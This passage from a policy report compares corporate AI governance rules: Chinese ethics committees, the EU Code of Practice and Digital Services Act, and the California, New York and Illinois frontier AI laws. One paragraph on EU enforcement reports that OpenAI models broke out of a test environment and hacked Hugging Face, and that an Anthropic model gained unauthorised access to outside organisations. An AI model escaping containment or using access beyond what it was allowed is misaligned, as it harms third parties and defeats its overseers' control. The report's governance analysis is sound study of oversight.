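4. An applicant who disagrees can appeal, but only to the same committee.
5. The committee reviews an approved project again, generally within 12 months, and can suspend or end it.

At a meeting of five, approval takes four votes, so two members can block a project. This gives the committee more formal power than Facebook's privacy committee, which cannot veto a launch. Two members can handle a case alone if the risk is minimal or the project has changed only slightly, but any doubt or disagreement sends it to a full meeting.

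Seven kinds of research also need a second review by outside experts. Four are biological or medical, such as research on altering the genes of human embryos. The other three are relevant to AI developers:

- systems that merge humans and computers and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- algorithms and models that can mobilise public opinion or steer social attitudes;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health.

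The provincial government or the relevant ministry organises the second review. The panel includes at least five leading experts in the field, along with specialists in areas such as ethics and law, and nobody may review a decision by their own ethics committee. The panel examines whether the committee's opinion was lawful and reasonable, and usually responds within 30 days. The committee then makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion, and must generally check the project every six months.

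In this second review, as with an offshore safety case, someone outside the company examines the argument before the work begins. The review could also help a supervisor that lacks its own experts, which was the American meat inspectors' problem. But the list omits models that could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. A powerful chatbot might still get a second review because it can influence public opinion, but the panel might then concentrate on that influence.

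### The AI-specific rules

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) published draft rules for AI in August 2025. MIIT and nine other bodies adopted the final version on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other government departments jointly*, and published it in early April. The rules took effect immediately but are still labelled a trial. The table compares the 2023 Measures with the draft and final rules. The draft text is from CSET's translation, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), and the final text is from the unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*.

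| | 2023 Measures | August 2025 draft | 2026 AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have a committee | Organisations doing ethically sensitive research in fields such as AI | Organisations "with the necessary prerequisites" | The same organisations as in 2023 |
| Who reviews if the firm has no adequate committee | Another organisation's committee | A service centre | A service centre |
| Whether one centre may do both reviews of a project | No service centres yet | Not addressed | Prohibited |
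| Risks the applicant must assess | Possible ethical risks | Risks from intended use, misuse and abuse | Risks from the expected application |
| Activities needing a second review | Seven, three of them relevant to AI | The same three | The same three |

The draft would have made the duty depend on a firm's means, so a company could have argued that it was not ready for a committee. The final rules returned to the 2023 test, which depends on the research. In its introduction, Geopolitechs says that all companies developing AI must have a committee, but the article it translates refers back to the narrower 2023 wording. *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*, by the European standards project SESEC, gives the typical committee size as at least five, but five is the quorum for a meeting and the minimum membership is still seven.

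Local authorities and ministries may set up the service centres, which must have full-time qualified staff and accept government supervision. CSET summarised the draft as requiring companies to set up committees or outsource them. The final text seems to treat outsourcing more as a fallback than a free choice, because a firm doing sensitive research must have a committee, and a centre takes over if the firm has none or its committee can't do the work. The rules don't exempt a company that shows another arrangement, such as a powerful risk officer, works just as well, whereas the EU's Code of Practice makes its risk committee optional.

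The change to the risk assessment may matter more than the change to the centres. The draft required applicants to consider how people might misuse or abuse their technology, but the final version omits this. A committee could still ask about misuse, since it must consider whether a model is controllable and has an emergency plan. But many of the severe risks of frontier AI come from misuse, and a developer could now submit a complete application without addressing it.

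The final rules also exempt AI from the second review if it is already subject to registration, filing or approval under other rules, and those rules make ethical compliance a condition or part of the oversight. MIIT's *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), an official explanation of the rules, says that this will reduce the burden on companies.

The exemption could be large. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a guide published by the law firm Han Kun, companies must already file recommendation algorithms and AI content generators that can sway public opinion. These overlap heavily with the second item on the list of AI activities needing expert review. The number of projects exempted from that review will depend on what the filing authorities ask about ethics. Geopolitechs reports that companies must submit proof of an ethics review when they file an algorithm, although the new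 rules do not require this. If so, a document from the company's own committee could replace the judgement of outside experts.

### Why officials and scholars favour committees

The policy began with a document that the Communist Party and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in March 2022. The document, reproduced in Xinhua's *中共中央办公厅 国务院办公厅印发《关于加强科技伦理治理的意见》* (2022), said that China's institutions for research ethics were incomplete, varied between fields and could no longer keep up with innovation. It called for "ethics first", meaning that organisations should prevent problems from the start of a project. CSET's *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* notes that the document made the institutions doing the research mainly responsible for reviewing it. This makes sense if people inside an organisation learn of risky projects long before officials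 do.

The 2023 Measures also aimed to make reviews uniform. A science ministry official quoted by Li (2023), in *Setting Ethical Guardrails for R&D*, said that they set unified requirements for review procedures, standards and conditions. 周, 孙 and 周 (2024), in *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考*, praise the Measures for making clear who is responsible and for introducing the second review.

The most direct case for prescribing a committee is made in *人工智能时代的科技伦理* (2025), a Xinmin Evening News article on the draft AI rules. It argues that a committee which guides, supervises and trains researchers builds ethics into an organisation's structure and daily work. Meyer and Rowan's theory of formal structures predicts roughly the opposite, that the committee will be kept apart from the real work. The article describes what a committee can do when its organisation takes it seriously, so it gives less reason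 to expect much from a company that sets one up reluctantly.

Critics have focused on oversight. Before the 2023 Measures came out, 操, 王 and 吕 (2023) wrote in *科技伦理治理的基本构成与实践思考* that China needed to improve its supervision of ethics reviews. SESEC points out that the 2026 rules have no penalties of their own and rely on existing laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal information.

### When projects and companies change

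The committee belongs to the whole organisation, so a developer can merge its research and product divisions without a new committee or an amendment to the law. If the membership changes, the developer updates its registration. Officials can also revise the list of activities that need a second review without rewriting the rules.

AI projects are harder to fit into the system than reorganisations. According to *History and Functions of Science and Technology Ethics Committees* (2024), a paper from Fudan University, ethics committees began in medicine and the life sciences and later spread to technology. A medical trial usually has a written plan, a known group of participants and an end date. An AI developer may train, adjust and release versions of a model continuously, and the Chinese rules don't specify when this work becomes a new activity. A change of plan that may alter the risks must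 go back to the committee, but the project leader decides whether to report it. Ball and Ramakrishnan raised a similar problem with laws that apply to each new model.

Wei Yiming, an industry expert quoted in *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026), said the AI rules take account of how quickly the technology changes. The rules do let two committee members approve minor changes. But a long series of minor changes can produce a very different model, and an annual follow-up might not catch this until several releases later.

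### How a firm could comply on paper

The easiest way to comply would be to fill the committee with employees who depend on the company for promotion, add an outside member who rarely objects, and treat most projects as low risk. The company could also decide that a project needs no review, since the project's leader makes the first assessment.

The Chinese rules have one advantage over a law that merely requires companies to create a post. Under the 2023 Measures, a company that goes ahead without approval commits a violation, as does anyone who obstructs a review. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, this raises the expected penalty *P* for ignoring the committee, so a refusal could stop even a very profitable project. But it also gives managers a stronger reason to make sure the committee never refuses. To counter this, the Measures make committee members liable for favouritism or neglect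 of duty, but an official would have to prove the neglect, which is difficult when the members met, discussed the project and voted for it.

### What supervisors and the public can see

In April 2023, 顾, 尤 and 郑 (2023) observed in *简评《科技伦理审查办法(试行)(征求意见稿)》* that many Chinese AI companies had started to build ethics committees before the law required them. SenseTime, known for its facial recognition software, set one up in 2020, and Alibaba announced one in 2022. Because these companies volunteered, their experience would be a poor guide to the effect of a mandate. The early studies of bank risk officers have the same limitation.

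The wider system is still incomplete. In May 2026, MIIT started a pilot programme in the provinces that host national zones for AI innovation. Its tasks include guiding organisations in setting up committees, exploring how to build the service centres and improving how ethics reviews are reported, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

Organisations must enter a new committee in a national register within 30 days, with its membership, charter and working rules, and file a report on its work by 31 March each year. According to the register's user manual, ISTIC's *国家科技伦理管理信息登记平台建设项目用户操作手册* (2023), the main screen shows supervisors each committee's name, its organisation, the number of members and the status of the entry. Further pages contain the list of members and attached documents. An official could quickly find a committee with only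 six members, but would learn almost nothing about whether the company listens to it.

For projects that need a second review, the register also holds the plan and the opinions of the committee and the experts. However, a company has to register such a project only after approving it, so the register is unlikely to show refusals. The annual reports could cover refusals, but the Measures do not require a count of projects that the committee refused or changed. The Measures also do not require committees to publish their decisions, and the manual describes user accounts only for supervisors, organisations, committees and researchers. The public therefore cannot use the register to find out whether an AI company's committee has ever stopped a project.

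Supervisors could learn more from the second reviews. If outside experts often rejected projects that one company's committee had approved, this would be good evidence that the committee was too lenient. Supervisors cannot make that comparison for projects that use the exemption.

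## The EU Code of Practice and its optional model structure

China requires some AI developers to have an ethics committee, whereas the EU lets developers decide whether to adopt the board committee, risk officer and internal audit function described in the Safety and Security chapter of its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote it as independent experts, and the European Commission published it in July 2025.

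The chapter is meant to help developers comply with Article 55 of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as loss of human control over a model or its use in making biological weapons, but it does not prescribe any committee or officer.

*Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that signing the Code is voluntary and that developers may show compliance by other appropriate methods. Developers that sign can still choose whether to adopt the structure the Code describes.

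### What Commitment 8 requires

Commitment 8 sets out the governance duties in three measures. Measure 8.1 requires a signatory to define clearly who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the company, and names four responsibilities. The right-hand column of the table shows the optional structure. A company that adopts all of it counts as having met the measure.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Arrangement that counts as compliance |
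|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or one or more suitable independent bodies |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run the research or product work that creates the risks, with operational managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with the risk processes and checking them | At least one top executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development |
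| Assurance | Telling the board or another independent body whether the processes are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with an internal audit function or equivalent, and outside assurance where appropriate |

A company that prefers another structure must still allocate the four responsibilities, in a way that suits its organisation, across five levels: the board or another independent body, the top executives, the operational teams, internal assurance providers, and external assurance providers. The last two are included only "if available", so a signatory without internal auditors need not hire any, although somebody must still provide the assurance.

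The optional structure is the three lines model with a board committee above it. Its firmest rule is that the risk officer must stay out of research and product development. The rest is fairly loose, since the officer has no power to stop a release, no guaranteed reporting line to the board and no protection against dismissal, and the committee has no required minimum number of meetings. Regulation YY sets stricter rules for large US banks on both meetings and reporting lines.

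A smaller developer can replace the committee with one board member, and its board can provide the assurance itself by periodically assessing the company's risk processes.

Measure 8.2 requires the company's management bodies to oversee whether the people with these responsibilities get enough staff, money, information and computing power for the risks involved. A risk team cannot test a large model without computing power. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems. When Jan Leike, the team's co-leader, resigned in May 2024, he wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power.

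Measure 8.3 requires a signatory to promote a healthy risk culture. The Code gives seven examples of indicators:

- leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework to staff;
- people can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk;
- staff who assess risks have enough independence, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking;
- anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns and know how to do so;
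- staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on their reports;
- the company reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year;
- the company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true.

The second indicator is the part of Commitment 8 closest to the release duty, but it is only an example. Some of the other indicators are hard to interpret. For example, staff who file no reports in a year may have had nothing to report, or may have been afraid to speak up.

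### How the text changed

The first draft, from November 2024, called for responsibility at board level, "such as by establishing a risk committee". A committee was therefore optional from the beginning, but because it was only an example, a company that set one up could not be sure that it had done enough. The final text removes much of that doubt by treating the structure it describes as compliance with Measure 8.1.

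The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, added performance indicators, internal audit, and new wording to accommodate different organisational structures. These changes worked against each other, since common indicators make companies, or at least their paperwork, more alike. The drafters warned that significant updates were still likely.

The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the performance indicators in March, about three months after they were introduced, following what it called a thorough review of feedback on the previous version. The final text includes indicators again, in the measure on culture, but only as examples, without targets. This seems a reasonable trade-off, because a company can easily improve a number without improving its governance. However, it gives the Commission's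 AI Office, which supervises these developers, less to compare between companies.

Industry's best-known objections were broader than governance. In July 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said Meta would not sign because the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Google signed but said it was worried about slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets.

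Kaplan's complaint has some basis in the case of Commitment 8, because Article 55 doesn't mention internal governance. The closest the Act comes is a recital, a non-binding explanatory passage, that gives governance processes as one example of managing risk. But a company can hardly assess and reduce its risks without making someone responsible for it, and Measure 8.1 requires little more than that.

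Civil society groups had the opposite worry. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, argued in April 2025 that the large developers had the best access to the drafters and had used it to weaken the Code. The third draft does mention separate workshops for providers. Siméon Campos, who works on AI risk management, defended the flexibility in a talk published as *The EU Code of Practice*. He called the chapter "very outcome focused" and said this left companies some room to innovate.

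### What the safe harbour protects

The safe harbour in Measure 8.1 doesn't cover resources or culture. A developer that appoints a chief risk officer but gives the officer only two staff can meet Measure 8.1 and still violate Measure 8.2. If somebody checks the staffing, Measure 8.2 partly prevents the easiest form of paper compliance, which is to appoint an officer without providing adequate resources.

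The described structure must also be "appropriate" for the risks of the company's models, which Samwald and colleagues define as suitable and necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office could therefore argue that a company's structure is inadequate even if it has all the described roles. Even following the whole Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, according to the Code's stated objectives. These qualifications make box-ticking riskier, but they also reduce the certainty that attracts companies to a safe harbour.

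Suppose a developer has no chief risk officer, and a council of senior researchers from outside the product team reviews each release. To comply with the Code, the developer would have to:

1. assign each of the four responsibilities to someone, which might mean giving assurance to a person outside the council;
2. describe the allocation in its safety framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy;
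3. keep track of its key decisions about risk, and of its reasons for relying on any particular best practice or more innovative process, so that it can show the AI Office on request.

Measure 8.1 doesn't require the developer to prove that the council works as well as a chief risk officer would. A recital in the Code says that alternative methods with equal or better safety results deserve recognition, but it doesn't make equal results a condition. On a strict reading, a company could satisfy Measure 8.1 by allocating responsibilities clearly, even if nobody carries them out well. Commitment 8 addresses effectiveness mainly through its other two measures. It is therefore a weaker outcome-based requirement than the release duty, which requires the developer to show that challenge is effective.

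Article 55 requires a developer that doesn't sign the Code to demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission then assesses.

The design works well when companies reorganise. If a developer merges its research and product divisions and its chief risk officer takes over part of the merged division, the company loses the safe harbour, because the officer now runs work that creates risk, but it has not necessarily broken the Code. It can give the monitoring job to another executive, or keep the arrangement and justify it.

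Either way, the company has to update its framework, log the change and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. Unlike a British offshore operator making a material change, it doesn't have to wait for permission. The EU's approach suits companies that reorganise often, but the AI Office may not learn that a new structure is worse until it is in place.

Signatories must also reassess the whole framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it has become inadequate. The Code's examples of such reasons include serious incidents and material changes in how the company develops models. They don't include a reorganisation, so a company might wait until its annual review to consider whether one has made the framework inadequate.

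### Who signed, and who does what

Campos listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Meta refused to sign, and the Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included no Chinese developer.

That November, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the companies' published safety frameworks with the Code. The table gives its findings for three of the responsibilities and includes Meta for comparison.

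| Developer | Oversight | Support and monitoring | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | A Responsible Scaling Officer | Audits of the security programme, with the findings going to management |
| OpenAI | A board committee that can reverse decisions | A Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations to company leaders | Regular outside audits of security controls |
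| Google DeepMind | Several internal councils | The AGI Safety Council, which periodically reviews how the framework is working | Auditing appears only as an example of a safeguard |
| xAI | No body identified | No body identified, but "risk owners" for particular risks | None mentioned |
| Meta (not a signatory) | A leadership team with unspecified members | Unclear | None mentioned |

Assurance was the weakest of the three. Where the frameworks required audits, these mostly covered security, so they would show whether a model could be stolen but not whether the company's risk assessments were sound. Anthropic's framework did recommend independent validation of risk assessments, but its audit findings went to management, while the Code calls for assurance to reach the board or another independent body.

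Oversight was stronger, at least on paper, and took several forms. Anthropic's trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect some of its directors, would probably qualify as an "independent body" under Measure 8.1. Google DeepMind's councils are less certain to qualify, because the Code does not define how independent such a body must be, and a council of the company's own executives might fall short.

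In October 2024 Anthropic named Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, as its risk officer too. If his job as chief science officer includes responsibility for research, this doesn't match the optional structure, which keeps the risk officer separate from research. Anthropic may have named a different executive for the purposes of the Code, or it could argue that a scientist who understands the models is a better monitor than someone outside the research. The Code permits such an argument, and the AI Office would have to judge it.

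The comparison is significantly limited because it relies on frameworks the companies published in 2025, before enforcement began, and a company may have internal auditors its public documents don't mention. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study, also relied on what companies had published when it scored twelve of them on risk governance and other criteria.

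Several developers have since written documents specifically for regulators. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. Every three to six months it produces a risk report, which goes to the board and the trust and which outsiders can review. xAI (2026) published a framework in June that borrows terms from the Code. OpenAI's framework matches its controls to the Code and to California's law, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

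A developer can have a good reason to keep a separate compliance document. Anthropic, for example, says its voluntary policy can go further than regulation requires. But having two documents makes it easier to keep the official structure separate from daily work, as Meyer and Rowan would predict. A supervisor would want to know which document staff use when they decide whether to release a model.

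### Whether the option is becoming compulsory

The Code as a whole already looks less optional than its legal status suggests. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), an analysis by a Dutch AI policy organisation, calls it the "default" way to demonstrate compliance. In guidelines issued in July 2025, the Commission suggests that a company that has not signed the Code could compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. It also warns that such a company may receive more requests for information. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, sees similar pressure in the AI Office's first formal questions. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, he writes that the office expects developers to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters "another way". His reading implies that this expectation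 applies even to Meta, which has not signed.

The pressure to adopt the structure inside Measure 8.1 seems much weaker. Some developers may still treat it as binding, much as food companies may treat the FDA's guides. Templates also make the structure easy to copy, and a small company could fill in the names and have a respectable document within a day. In August 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a sample framework for an imaginary developer (METR, 2025). Its section on risk responsibility has the same three parts as Commitment 8. A revised version, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (METR, 2025), also draws mainly on the Code.

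By November 2025, however, the largest developers had not converged on the structure the Code describes. Their governance bodies included a trust, a board committee and a set of internal councils, most of which they had created before the Code existed. A developer that already has a working body loses little by keeping it, because the alternative route in Measure 8.1 requires little extra proof. Smaller developers and new entrants are more likely to treat the described structure as a checklist. More developers could adopt it if the AI Office begins to question unusual structures, because they would then have a reason to prefer the one it has agreed not to question.

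### The compulsory version for online platforms

The EU took a firmer approach with large online platforms and search engines. Article 41 of the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online content, requires every service with more than about 45 million monthly users in the EU to have a compliance function that is independent of its operations. The main requirements are these:

- The head of the function must be an independent senior manager with no other responsibilities that would blur the role.
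- The head must report directly to the company's management body and may warn it about risks.
- The company cannot remove the head without the management body's prior approval.
- The company must give the Commission the head's name and contact details.
- The management body must approve and review the company's policies on risk at least once a year.

These rules supply much of what the Code's risk officer lacks. They also make a vacancy easier to notice, because the Commission knows whom to contact. Under the Code, a developer must describe how it allocates responsibility, but Measure 8.1 doesn't require it to report who holds each post.

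Article 41 still contains some outcome-based wording. The compliance function must have "sufficient authority, stature and resources", which nobody can confirm from a name and contact details. The Digital Services Act therefore adds an annual audit by an outside firm, which must cover Article 41 and the platform's other main duties. The platform pays the auditor, which creates the same conflict of interest that Gray criticised in Facebook's privacy assessments.

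Google, Meta and Microsoft all run services covered by Article 41 of the Digital Services Act. Meta has declined to sign the Code of Practice, which makes a risk officer optional, but Article 41 requires it to have an independent compliance head for Facebook and Instagram. This suggests that a similar rule for AI developers would be workable, at least for big companies, but it doesn't show that the rule would make models safer. The Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned misleading verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data, so it provides little evidence of whether compliance heads influence decisions.

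### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

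The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the office asked developers how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She mentioned no questions about committees, risk officers or internal audit.

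Leaving these out may have been sensible. The question about outsiders' recommendations probably reveals more about governance than an organisation chart would, because it concerns whether a warning ever changed anything. But the omission means that the AI Office has not publicly tested Commitment 8, and nobody outside the Office knows what it would consider a clear allocation of responsibilities or an adequate budget for a risk team.

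Two incidents that summer gave the AI Office a more urgent reason to ask. OpenAI's models broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the office documents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman had already told developers in September to "get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could restrict or recall models.

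In November the Commission asked the two companies for more detail on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises these questions and an open letter in which several civil society groups ask the Commission to use its full powers. The groups point out that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and urge the EU to build the capacity to verify them. Their point applies strongly to Commitment 8, because developers describe their own governance and officials in Brussels have few independent ways to find out whether the risk officer is respected or ignored. One is the AI Office's confidential channel for whistleblowers, since the people who know are mostly employees.

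*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

A formal case could be the first to examine who inside a developer knew about a risk and what they did. But it may fail because the AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment during internal research, but legal experts doubt that the Act extends so far. Signatories to the Code have agreed to manage risks throughout a model's life, including its development, but if those experts are right, the Commission may be unable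 to penalise a company for poor governance of a model it is still testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate the company, whatever the status of its models, would avoid this problem.

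## US frontier AI laws that let developers describe their own governance

Laws in California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they govern themselves, and then to follow it. The three states regulate many of the same companies as the EU, but their laws contain no model structure like the one in the Code. California's law took effect in January 2026. New York's takes effect in January 2027 and the main duties in Illinois begin a year later, so the only practical experience so far comes from California.

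### How the responsible officer disappeared

California and New York both started with more prescriptive bills. SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers to put senior staff in charge of compliance, hire an outside auditor every year and file an annual statement signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. It would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it did not address smaller developers, according to CIO Dive. The senior staff and auditor requirements were not his main objection, but SB 53, which he signed a year later, includes neither. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53.

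New York's RAISE Act originally required each large developer to write a safety protocol that designated senior compliance personnel, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. In her memorandum, she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

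The amended act copies most of California's wording and no longer mentions senior compliance personnel, so it is less specific about governance than the version Hochul criticised. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

### What the three laws require

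California's *SB 53* (2025) defines a large frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection to model thresholds still applies despite the revenue threshold, because the law does not cover a company that reaches a dangerous capability with less computation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can make them.

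A large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". New York and Illinois use the same words. The clause does not specify who should be responsible, how senior they should be or whom they should report to.

Another of the ten subjects is closer to the release duty. The developer must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The reviewer doesn't have to be independent of the product team.

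An analysis prepared for the California Legislature says that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. The word "whether" suggests that a developer could admit to having no governance practices. The statute itself requires developers to describe how they approach these practices, which seems to imply that they have some, but a very thin description might still comply. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is worded a little more strongly, requiring a framework that describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject.

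The table compares the main governance provisions. The Illinois column follows the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, from before the governor signed the bill in July 2026.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Named people | None | Three contacts for official inquiries | Three contacts for official inquiries |
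| Outside audit | None, but the framework must describe any use of third parties | The same as California | Every year from 2028 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general |
| Who can sue over the framework | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

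None of the three state laws holds an executive personally liable for how the company is governed. The contacts under the New York and Illinois laws are responsible for receiving the government's questions but not for the risks. Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, by contrast, the named executive can be fined for failing to take reasonable steps.

California does prescribe one small piece of structure, a channel through which certain employees of a large developer can anonymously report a serious danger or a violation of the law. The developer must update the employee every month on its investigation, and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director accused of wrongdoing. This gives safety staff a fixed reporting line to the board, which doesn't make the directors act but would make it harder for them to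 claim later that nobody had told them. The Illinois bill contains the same channel, but the RAISE Act does not.

The channel covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who sees a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### Following a plan and having a good one

A duty to publish and follow a governance plan does not require a developer to show that the plan is effective. Suppose developer A's framework has the head of product review safety tests and decide on releases. If the company publishes and follows that framework, it complies with SB 53, even though nobody independent can challenge a release. Developer B's framework requires an independent risk officer to approve every release in writing. If developer B ships one update without that approval, it violates SB 53, even though its governance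 is probably better than developer A's.

SB 53 therefore gives cautious lawyers a reason to remove commitments from a developer's framework. If a framework contains 40 verifiable commitments, and each has a 2 per cent chance of being broken in a given year, the chance of breaking at least one is 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55 per cent (assuming the breaches are independent). With ten commitments, it is about 18 per cent. Competition and public criticism give developers a reason to keep commitments in, since an empty framework looks bad, and New York's requirement of detail should also help.

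British offshore operators also have to follow procedures they wrote themselves, but a regulator must first accept the safety case that contains them. No official in the three states has to accept a developer's framework. Like the offshore regime, SB 53 penalises failure to follow the plan, but it doesn't require a regulator to judge whether the plan is adequate.

Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* argues that starting with structured transparency lets the state build up the evidence that later regulation would need, without freezing a technology of great economic and scientific importance. Schuett and colleagues gave similar advice, but they wanted regulators to monitor compliance closely, and SB 53 gives California's attorney general no power to inspect developers routinely. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis*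 (2026) scored the law against ten principles, including accountability and governance, and found a "foundational but limited" regime only partly or vaguely aligned with them.

Still, the duty to comply helps somewhat with verification. A member of the safety team who sees a release go ahead without a promised review has something definite to report, and SB 53 protects safety staff who report it to the attorney general. A colleague who thinks the promised review is worthless has a much weaker case, and would need reasonable cause to believe there was a specific and substantial danger to the public.

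The penalties are small. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, while the EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover would be $600 million. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, this makes *P* too low for a firm to heed a warning when doing so is expensive. If delaying a model by a month would cost $100 million, a single $1 million penalty would not change the decision, even if the company were certain to be caught. The fine alone would deter only misconduct that saves a company little money, though an attorney general might count many violations, and the bad publicity could cost more than the fine.

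SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance with their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This prohibition could matter more than the duty to follow the framework, because it covers blog posts and interviews as well as the framework itself. The law does not replace other legal duties, so a misleading framework could also lead to a consumer protection case like the one the FTC brought against Facebook.

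### What developers have published

The largest developers had safety frameworks before any state required them. The legislature acknowledged this in SB 53's findings but added that not all developers were reporting consistently or in enough detail. The law therefore mainly makes existing promises enforceable and covers companies that had made few.

The table compares two of the best-known frameworks as they stood in 2025, before SB 53 took effect.

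| | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, May 2025 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on release | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The company's leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Who can object | The officer, whose approval is needed, and staff, who can report breaches anonymously | The advisory group, which can recommend against release, and a board committee, which can reverse the decision |
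| Who checks | An outside reviewer, about once a year, on whether the company followed the main procedures | Outside auditors, on security controls |
| Earlier versions | September 2023, October 2024, March 2025 | December 2023 |

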